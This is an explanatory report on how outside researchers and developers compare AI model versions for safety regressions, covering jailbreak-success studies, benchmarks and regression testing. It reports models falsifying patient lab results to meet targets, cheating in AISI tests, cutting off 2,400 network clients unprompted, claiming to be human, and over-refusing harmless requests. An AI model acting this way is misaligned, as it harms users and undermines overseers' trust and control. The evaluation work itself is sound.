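The GPT-4o update is the best argument for leaving the decision to people's judgment. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so no threshold could have caught it, and the only warning came from testers who couldn't quite say what was wrong. The next new kind of failure will probably also lack a test. A strict rule can also block a good release. If OpenAI had blocked every release that significantly increased hallucination, it could not have shipped the October 2025 update, which made ChatGPT much safer for people in distress.

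The same freedom lets a company persuade itself to launch. When OpenAI paused some of its model work on August 18, 2026, Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. They had different models and may both have been right, but outsiders can't tell whether they were if the rule depends on what executives feel.

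A company could let staff hold back a model that passes every test, as OpenAI promised in May 2025, but forbid anyone to release one that fails a threshold in a few grave categories, such as sexual content involving children. In other categories, the company could still accept a loss beyond its stated margin if it published the loss and its reasons on launch day. Under this rule, the October 2025 update would have gone out with an explanation of why better answers to people in crisis justified an increase in hallucination. GPT-4o's testers could have stopped the April update without proving their case.

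Even then, the company would be setting its own thresholds and evaluating its own model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The shelving supports both points, since OpenAI gave up a more capable model on the advice of its own researchers, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone outside the company could have forced it to.

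## What outside comparisons of model versions have found

Since 2023, academics, watchdog groups and government testers have compared new AI models with older ones and published the results. Their conclusions have often differed from the developers'.

### GPT-4 in 2023: behavior and capability

In the summer of 2023, many users were sure that GPT-4 had got worse since its launch in March. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions. On one task, deciding whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply, which seemed to prove the users right.

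Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. They tried 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version usually checked for divisors, even when it appeared to. The update had mostly replaced one guess with the other, which showed up as a large drop in accuracy because the original test contained only primes.

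Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. In their final results, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on primes and rose from 70.4% to 99.8% on composites. Overall accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, partly because the June version didn't follow an instruction to think step by step. Its answers averaged about 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. The March version did better in this test than in Narayanan and Kapoor's because Chen and colleagues included even numbers, which it could recognize as composite, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30.

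The programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% of the March answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain such results by distinguishing capability from behavior. A capability is something a model can do with the right prompt, and behavior is what it does with a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then regularly adjust its behavior with fine-tuning, which is much cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed a lot and that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability. They added that this is little comfort to a programmer whose product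 has stopped working.

The distinction between capability and behavior matters for safety claims because refusing is a behavior. Chen and colleagues also asked 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer. GPT-4 answered 21 of them directly in March and 5 in June, but it had probably not lost any information. With a jailbreak that was popular at the time, the March version answered 78 and the June version answered 31. The June version was safer in that it gave out dangerous material less readily, but the right prompt could still elicit it.

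A rise in harmful answers matters even if the old model contained the same knowledge, because the answers can do the same harm to users and to others. A tester who claims that a model has lost a capability has to try many prompts and fail to bring it out, but can show a safety regression just by finding that the model behaves worse under the conditions in which people use it.

Even GPT-4's drop from 21 answers to 5 may reflect a greater reluctance to answer anything delicate rather than a better ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones. Over the same three months, the share of opinion-poll questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

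Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion poll changed between March and June. They also ran each version twice, a check worth copying. The repeat runs disagreed on only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% came from the update.

### Newer models are safer on average, with exceptions

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as one to ignore an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless rewrites of them. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response to a harmful instruction violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

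The average model's violation rate was 54.4%, but newer models generally had lower rates. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that every newer model is safer than every older one. This is good evidence of progress across the industry, but it is compatible with many regressions. If the data roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.61 means that the newer model is less safe in about 28% of randomly chosen pairs. Among proprietary models, where the correlation was −0.40, the figure is about 36%. Many of these pairs contain models from different companies or models released years apart, so the percentages are a poor guide to whether one company's next update will be less safe.

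Some of the differences between versions came from how readily they refused. Among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations refused more of the harmless instructions, with a rank correlation of −0.89, and the seven Gemini models showed nearly the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions, compared with an average of 11.9% for all 72 models. Violations and over-refusal were unrelated across all 72 models, but a customer choosing between two versions of Claude would probably have to accept more over-refusal to get fewer violations.

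*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compares older and newer models within each of nine product families, using the same 40 scenarios. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, now includes models from 2026. In each scenario, an agent has a legitimate job, a set of rules and a target that it can't honestly meet. In one, it must invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. MiniMax M2.7 rewrote the lab results of the other 25.

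Each scenario has two versions, one with an order to hit the target and one with only an incentive to hit it, so each model had up to 80 runs. A panel of AI models scored the runs from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as misconduct.

| Family and versions | Older model | Newer model | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
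| GPT, 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen (small), 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
| Kimi K2, 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus, 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM, 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M, 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen (large), 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
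| Gemini Pro, 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

Misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, but most of the changes could be due to chance. Li and colleagues claim only two, the rises for Grok and GPT, based on intervals that pair the two versions' results on each scenario. Nine comparisons carry a fair chance of at least one false alarm. The rise for Grok is large enough to remain significant after correcting for this, while the rise for GPT is borderline.

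Whether a new version counts as a regression also depends on whether one measures the rate of misconduct or its severity. By rate, there were two clear regressions and no clear improvements. Average severity, however, clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini, and roughly halved for GLM, from 1.96 to 0.92. It clearly rose only for Grok, since the rise for GPT could be chance.

The GPT result also depends on which models judge the runs, and no human checked the scores. GPT-5.5 was on the panel, but Li and colleagues left out its verdicts on its own runs. If they had included those verdicts, three of GPT-5.5's 17 bad runs would have counted as safe, and the rise since GPT-5.1 would have been about 11 points instead of 15.

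The benchmark also has only forty scenarios, and small details can greatly affect how often the models misbehave. In two scenarios with almost the same task, they misbehaved 66.7% of the time when preparing a journal submission and 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. Li and colleagues recommend the benchmark for comparing versions of a model and warn against using it to estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

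When Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the 17 runs in which it had misbehaved, it recognized 14 as unethical. Grok 4.20 recognized 46 of its 49. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the models usually had the capability to recognize misconduct but behaved badly anyway.

The hospital robot test and ODCV-Bench found opposite trends for GPT models. In the robot test, Nakao and Takemoto found that the models became steadily safer with release date, up to GPT-5.4. On ODCV-Bench, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.1. The absence of GPT-5.5 from the robot test might explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the robot's instructions were openly harmful, while the agents in ODCV-Bench had legitimate tasks and strong incentives to cheat, and a model can get better at refusing harmful instructions while becoming less honest in how it carries out legitimate ones.

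### When a reply counts as harm

Many outside comparisons use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and report the share that succeed. The result depends on what counts as success. Mitra (2026) found this in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* when he revised his own study. He tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. For each one, a program evolved a large collection of attacks in three separate runs, and a small language model judged the answers. He also tried 400 standard harmful prompts unchanged.

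| Model | Evolved attacks, harmful answers | Evolved attacks, all non-refusals | Standard prompts, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 33.9% | 4.6% |

In the first version of the paper, Mitra counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. This made the attacks look two to three times as effective as they were, because the model often engaged with the request without writing anything the judge considered harmful. On copyright, the first version reported 100% success against every generation, while the corrected figures range from about 16% to 34%. Gemma 3 is worst by either measure, but the rise from Gemma 2 is 23 points if every non-refusal counts and 15 points if only harmful answers count.

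Every run against Gemma 3 found more harmful answers than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few to establish statistical significance. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them are the most lopsided split and its mirror image, so the p-value can't go below 2 in 20, or 0.10. Mitra originally reported p-values of about 0.03 because of a software error, and he now makes no claim of significance.

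The simpler test gives stronger evidence, since a rise from 5.2% to 11.3% on 400 prompts has a p-value of about 0.002 even without pairing the results. Mitra's own fixed set of prompts found the rise and fall, although he writes that static benchmarks would miss it entirely. The judge model is less reliable. A larger model reviewed 46 answers that the small judge had labeled harmful and agreed on only 34.

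The overall score also hides large differences between categories of harm. Gemma 4 is the safest generation on average, and attacks in the cybercrime category almost never worked against it, but misinformation attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for Gemma 2. The study also can't show why Gemma 3 did worse, because Gemma 3 was the first generation that could process images but also differed from Gemma 2 in size and training.

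In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models, and later their successors, on the same 726 adversarial prompts written by 26 professional testers. Half the prompts were text only and half included an image. People who didn't know which model had written an answer rated how harmful it was.

The attack success rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Sonnet 4.5. It fell for the newer models from Mistral (62% to 55%) and Alibaba's Qwen family (39% to 34%). GPT's entire increase came from prompts with images, where the rate rose from 9% to 27%. On text-only prompts, it fell from 30% to 26%.

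Several problems limit what these figures can show. The newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often, but the study has no benign prompts, so it can't show whether they had become worse at recognizing harmful requests or just more willing to answer. Ford and colleagues also didn't have the old models' answers rated again alongside the new ones. Seventeen people rated the first set and twelve rated the second, so a stricter second group would have made every new model look worse. Stricter rating can't be the whole explanation, though, because two families improved. The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-4o, giving success rates below 7% for both kinds of prompt in the main text and the higher figures in an appendix. The changes it reports match the appendix.

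### GPT-5 and GPT-4o

The best-known outside comparison came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, in October 2025. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that researchers sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. They judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

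CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called GPT-5 an "upgrade" that caused more potential harm. Landymore declared in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 was officially worse in the way that matters most.

Eleven extra harmful answers out of 120 are not enough on their own to show that the newer model is more likely to give harmful answers. The unpaired 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 22. Because both models answered the same prompts, the increase could still be statistically significant by the usual test, but only if their verdicts differed on 31 prompts or fewer. The figures in the news coverage don't show whether they did.

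The difference between 9% and 99% can't be chance, but it is harder to interpret because "encouragement" covers both good and harmful answers. Encouraging the user to continue was right if GPT-5 offered to find a crisis line or to keep talking until a friend arrived, but plainly dangerous if it offered more tips on hiding an eating disorder.

CCDH found that GPT-5 gave more harmful answers than GPT-4o and blamed OpenAI's switch from refusals to safe completions, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The switch could plausibly explain the higher number of harmful answers. For example, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note, and GPT-5 agreed. CCDH dismissed GPT-5's warnings as token because they often appeared right beside the risky material. OpenAI's research had found GPT-5 safer than o3, which doesn't contradict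 CCDH's comparison with GPT-4o.

OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and that the study did not reflect improvements made in early October. These included an updated model, parental controls and automatic routing of some conversations to safer models.

The point about the API is a fair objection to the claim that ChatGPT became more dangerous, but a much weaker one to the comparison of the two models, since GPT-4o presumably lacked the same protections. Those protections didn't always work, either. In a separate investigation on September 16, described in CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl on ChatGPT itself and still got harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders, though they sometimes had to add a false excuse. That test didn't include GPT-4o for comparison,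 so it can't show whether ChatGPT had become worse.

OpenAI's better argument is its October update, which it estimated had cut answers falling short of its standards by 65–80%. A cut that large in CCDH's test would have left GPT-5 with between 13 and 22 harmful answers, far fewer than GPT-4o's 52. But OpenAI used its own standards, and it describes the update as a change to ChatGPT's default model, so the update may not have reached companies using the API. By making this argument, OpenAI also comes close to conceding that the version people used in August and September had a serious problem.

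### Comparing how often models cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has compared several GPT versions on a different kind of misbehavior, cheating. In its tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system, and it cheats if it breaks certain rules to get there faster. Over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

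These differences are too small to call an improvement followed by a regression. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 5, which is consistent with neutral drift but also with cheating having increased by almost half. If many of the runs repeated the same tasks, the uncertainty is larger.

### Why outsiders and developers disagree

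An outsider and a developer can reach opposite verdicts on what seems to be the same release without either making a mistake, often because they tested different things. Outsiders tend to use the API because they can send thousands of prompts automatically, while a developer defending a release usually has the finished product in mind.

Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested developer systems and consumer products separately, and its results suggest that consumer products aren't always safer. The most resistant developer system gave harmful answers to under 2% of the attacks, while the most permissive consumer product did so for about two-thirds. The two may come from different companies, so the gap between them doesn't measure what a product's safeguards add. Even so, a company can't answer a bad API result just by pointing out that it has a consumer product,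 and has to test both versions of that product.

Outsiders and developers also define harm differently. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. About a week later, PopSci's *OpenAI’s newest ChatGPT update can still spread conspiracy theories* reported tests by a watchdog and by its own staff suggesting that GPT-4 might be more harmful than its predecessor. The tests asked for misinformation, so GPT-4 could have been better both at refusing what OpenAI prohibited and at writing a persuasive conspiracy theory. SpeechMap's volunteers depart further from developers' standards by counting many refusals as failures. Outsiders don't have to accept the policy a developer uses to grade answers, but they should publish their own standard in enough detail for others to apply it.

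The age of a test can reverse the result of a comparison. Mitra used a program to evolve attacks against each Gemma generation, then tried those attacks on the other generations. The attacks evolved against Gemma 2 produced harmful answers from that model 19.0% of the time, but attacks evolved against other generations, older or newer, succeeded at most 6.7% of the time against Gemma 3. A regression test built from the Gemma 2 attacks would therefore have made Gemma 3 look far safer, even though fresh attacks evolved against Gemma 3 itself succeeded 33.7% of the time. Developers who build tests from their old models' failures risk the same mistake, as do outsiders who reuse a published set of prompts, especially if the developer has trained on it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list such contamination among the hard problems of evaluating language models, along with results that depend on the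 wording of a prompt.

Small samples add to the disagreement. Few outsiders can afford thousands of graded conversations with two models, so their results vary more than a developer's, and the surprising ones get the most attention. A campaign group that found no difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o would have had little to publicize. Developers have the opposite incentive, and their larger samples help the public only if they publish the sample sizes and the uncertainty in their results.

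Some disputes can't be resolved later because nobody recorded exactly which model was tested. Chen and colleagues used dated snapshots, so Narayanan and Kapoor could rerun the experiment and find its flaw within days. Ford and colleagues list GPT-4o and GPT-5 without dates, although OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behavior sharply in April 2025 and GPT-5's in October. If another group repeated the study and got a different result, it would be hard to tell whether one group was wrong or the two had tested different versions. During the dispute over GPT-4, Willison (2023) doubted that the model had got worse. He thought the biggest story might be the lack of release notes, since nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without explanation.

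## Proposals for stable baselines and disclosure of changes

Outsiders could correct the prime-number test of GPT-4 because OpenAI still offered both date-stamped versions of the model. Several proposals would make such checks routine by keeping something fixed as the models change.

| Proposal | What stays fixed | Who compares | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshots with notice before retirement | The old model | Companies that build on it, outside researchers | Losses on a customer's own tasks |
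| Permanent regression set | The test prompts | Developers, customers or outside testers | Old failures that return, slow declines |
| Written specification | The standard for a good answer | Developers or outside auditors | A release that is no worse than a bad predecessor |
| Legal duty to assess and report | The minimum a developer must disclose | Developers, with a regulator or the public reading the result | Increases in catastrophic risk |
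| Behavior changelog | The form of the announcement | Developers, with anyone able to check | Changes that users would not connect with an update |

### Fixed versions

A dated snapshot lets a company test a replacement model before switching to it. For example, a company that runs a homework helper can send its own prompts to both versions, compare the results prompt by prompt, and stay with the old version until it is satisfied with the new one. This can catch regressions that no system card covers, since few general safety tests contain many questions from children about homework.

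Comparing a new model with the old version requires the old version to stay available long enough to test. In its documentation page *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, including the chat models, which are closest to what people use in ChatGPT. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

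These periods suit a company planning a migration better than a researcher comparing versions. In August 2026, OpenAI's retest showed GPT-5.3 Instant doing much worse on self-harm conversations than at its launch in March. OpenAI had already scheduled the model's removal from the API for August 10, so outsiders had little or no time to find out why its results had worsened. OpenAI plans to remove the first GPT-5 snapshot on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after its release. After that, only developers who can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI might still be able to run it.

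Pinning a model version doesn't fully protect against behavior changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 while the API stayed the same. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests. The remedy is to rerun a few tests on the pinned version about once a week, even without an announced update.

#### The protests over GPT-4o

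Most ChatGPT users can't pin a version. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, including one who called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Some found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for complex work. Others cared more about being able to choose a model than about which one was better.

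OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, but not as a fixed version. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) includes this in a history of the #keep4o protest movement. Many of the protesters valued GPT-4o for sensitive or emotional conversations.

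On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative support users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The share was presumably higher among paying customers, the only users who could choose it. Programmers who used the matching API model had received three months' notice, while ChatGPT users got two weeks. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep the model.

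Low use was probably not the only reason. Small also mentions several wrongful-death lawsuits that named GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. If so, the protesters were asking for an unchanging version of a model that OpenAI considered less safe.

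Wu collected 61,846 posts that used the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that a technical successor doesn't necessarily replace what users had. The posts are good evidence of what the protesters wanted, which included GPT-4o itself and a say in how OpenAI manages and retires its models. Because the posts all come from the protest's own hashtag, they are poor evidence of how many users agreed with it.

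In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the protesters' claim that the new models had lost their empathy. They compared GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, such as one with a teenager who self-harms, and they ran each model through each conversation five times. A language model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

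| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy barely differed among the three models. The newer models recognized crises better but gave worse advice, and both trends were statistically significant. Some individual scenarios showed larger differences than the averages. Early in the conversation with the self-harming teenager, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognizing the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, the advice score fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini. Keeman and Keeman combine their measures into one score that gives crisis detection the most weight, and the three models were indistinguishable on that score.

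So the change was contested, at least in this test. The test doesn't fully resolve the protesters' complaint, because GPT-5-mini is a small model and not the one OpenAI recommended to them, and an automated grader may judge empathy differently than they do. The reference version is also a problem. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but Wu notes that it never released a dated snapshot of the later version. The newest snapshot is from November 2024, so researchers who use it are testing an older model than the one people were trying to save.

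A developer could withdraw an old model from the public but let approved researchers keep running it. The main objection to keeping old models is that their faults remain. If GPT-4o often missed signs that a child was in danger, leaving it in ChatGPT would have meant that some children kept talking to it. Old models also take up computing capacity. Neither objection justifies ending all access, because researchers could run the model without exposing the public to it, at a small fraction of the cost.

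Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Its documentation, *Model deprecations*, acknowledges that researchers still lose access to past models for comparative studies, and says that Anthropic hopes to make these models public again at some point. Until then, only Anthropic can use the preserved weights as a baseline.

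### Fixed tests

An evaluator can store a fixed set of prompts, run every release on it and look for answers that have got worse. Keeping the prompts takes fewer resources than keeping a fixed model. Because the prompts never change, the evaluator can also use them to detect cumulative drift across several releases.

A fixed test becomes less useful as developers learn it. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) therefore proposes testing each update on two sets of prompts, a permanent one and a fresh one with new kinds of requests. Suppose the old model gives safe answers to 96% of the permanent prompts and 95% of the fresh ones, and the new model scores 99% and 91%. The permanent set alone would show an improvement. Together, the results suggest that the developer trained the new model on the permanent prompts, or on something much like them, and that it got worse on other requests. Both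 models have to answer the fresh prompts for the comparison to be valid.

Abbas and colleagues also define a simple measure of drift between version t and version t + 1:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)].

Here x is a request and g is the type of response it gets, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a human. D is the flip rate, the share of requests for which g changes between releases. If 40 of 1,000 requests change from answer to refusal and 25 change from refusal to answer, D is 6.5%, although the refusal rate has risen by only 1.5 points. A high D is not necessarily bad, because the changes may be improvements, but calculating it identifies the 65 responses the evaluator needs to read. D doesn't measure changes in an answer's content. If a model used to respond to a suicidal user with a crisis line and now responds with a list of methods, both responses count as answers, so the change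 doesn't raise D. Abbas and colleagues therefore also grade the content of the answers.

#### Saturation and old mistakes

A permanent prompt set eventually becomes too easy. For example, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 Instant all scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's biology prompts. Such a set can't show improvement, but it is still worth keeping because it can show a loss, which is what a regression set is for. The evaluator should add harder prompts as a separate set with its own score, so that the old scores stay comparable.

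Training to the test is harder to prevent. An outside body could keep some of the prompts secret, but to test a hosted model it has to send them to the developer's servers. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree not to train on prompts from outside evaluators of the most serious risks, or on the answers, without express permission. The evaluators still have to trust the developer to comply, and they have to replace prompts now and then in case it doesn't.

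A frozen set can also preserve mistakes. A test that OpenAI wrote under its old refusal policy might count a general overview of how car thieves work as a failure, though its newer policy allows one. A model that follows the new policy better would then fail the test more often. Evaluators can avoid this by freezing the prompts but not the grades. If they also store every model's answers, they can regrade them all when the policy changes, including those from models that no longer exist. SpeechMap regraded its stored answers when it replaced its judge. Stored answers don't help with a new prompt, because the old model would have to be run again to answer it.

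The test also has to remain usable after the tool that hosts it shuts down. OpenAI's Evals platform let customers store and run their own tests. OpenAI scheduled it to close on November 30, 2026, and directed customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

#### Checks by the companies that build on a model

Chishti and colleagues want the customer to run the tests, because a developer can't know what each application needs. The customer first writes a "production contract", a list of behaviors that the application depends on, with a minimum score for each. It then groups its test prompts by what could go wrong and runs each prompt several times. Finally, a "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with its minimum and holds back the update for review if any group falls short. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format its output correctly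 every time and commit no security violations.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method by hand on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Performance was largely stable across models for database and authentication code, but not for structured output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed some of the structured output tasks, and Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in the wrong programming language. Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers take this as a sign of a silent change to the service, but chance could equally explain it, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and found that identical prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

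That randomness is the main difficulty with strict gates. A model that formats its output correctly 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting 100 prompts in a row right, so requiring a perfect score would usually block an update that had changed nothing. A rule of no violations on 25 prompts can be too lenient, because a model could pass it with a true violation rate of up to about 12%. Chishti and colleagues admit they set their thresholds by intuition. A customer could do better by setting a non-inferiority margin for each group and running the old version alongside the new one.

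A gate also requires an earlier version that the customer can keep using. If the developer changes a model without changing its name, the customer's test can show that something broke, but the customer can't decline the update and can only rewrite its prompts or switch to another model.

### Fixed standards

Developers who use a permanent test set still judge a release mainly by how its predecessors did. They could instead judge each release against a written account of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution of about 30,000 words, which describes Claude's values and priorities. Judging releases this way answers Mowshowitz's objection that a new model can match its predecessor and still not be good enough.

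One group of researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable tenets. For each tenet, they had Claude Opus 4.5 act as an auditor and build a scenario of up to 30 turns that pressured the tested model to break it. Claude then reviewed the suspicious transcripts and confirmed or rejected each apparent violation.

| Model | Transcripts | Confirmed violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200 | 30 | 15.0% |
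| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 15 | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 204 | 9 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 267 | 33 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 207 | 31 | 15.0% |

The Sonnet models clearly improved. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the unpaired 95% interval for the fall in the violation rate runs from about 1 to 9 points. The difference between the two Opus models could easily be due to chance. The rates are also rough, because the researchers ran most scenarios only once and a second method of searching for failures found violations that the first had missed.

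The transcripts are more informative than the rates. In one, Opus 4.6 was monitoring a computer network when it saw unusual activity at about three in the morning, waited about three minutes for a human to reply, and then cut off 2,400 clients, though the activity was a routine backup. A test that only compares how often two models refuse harmful requests would never produce this failure. An auditor working through the tenets had a reason to look for it, because the constitution tells Claude to avoid drastic action on its own initiative.

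In four of Opus 4.6's seven violations, a company's instructions gave the model a human identity, and the model claimed to be a real person when a customer sincerely asked. The constitution says that Claude must never do this, but it also tells Claude to lean toward following the company's instructions. The researchers suspect that failures like this come from competing instructions in the document rather than poor training. If they are right, Anthropic should revise the constitution before concluding that the model is at fault.

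The document a model is tested against matters as much as the reference version it is compared with. GPT-5.2 violated Anthropic's constitution in 15.0% of its transcripts. When researchers tested it against OpenAI's Model Spec, the rate was 3.6% at medium reasoning and 7.1% at low reasoning, the latter higher than the 5.1% they found for GPT-5. The 15.0% figure is not evidence that GPT-5.2 behaved as badly as Sonnet 4, because OpenAI never trained it to follow Anthropic's constitution.

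Outsiders also can't use a company's own document to judge whether the company's goals are right. DeepSeek's R1-0528 probably followed Chinese rules on political speech better than the previous version did, and its critics objected to that. Outsiders who reject a company's document need their own standard, as SpeechMap has.

#### When the document changes

Developers revise these documents, and a revision can make a model look better without any change in its behavior. Suppose a developer relaxes its specification just before a release, and that an evaluator grades both models by both versions of the document:

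| Violation rate | Old document | New document |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 2% |
| New model | 5% | 3% |

The new model is one percentage point worse than the old one under either document, but if the developer tests each model only against the document in force at its launch, it will report a fall from 4% to 3%. That apparent improvement comes entirely from the relaxed rules. An evaluator who has kept the old document and the old model's answers can fill in all four cells with little extra work.

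The two columns won't always agree. A model that had learned to give the newly permitted answers might do worse by the old document and better by the new one. The developer would then have to defend the policy revision on its merits. Applying current documents to older models requires similar care. Anthropic had not trained Sonnet 4 on the constitution, and GPT-4o predates the current Model Spec, so their high violation rates measure how far they are from today's standards, not whether either company broke its own rules at the time.

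### What the law requires

#### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains a legal test that sounds like a regression test. The chapter is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers of the most advanced models can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. It covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that come from the most advanced capabilities, and its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

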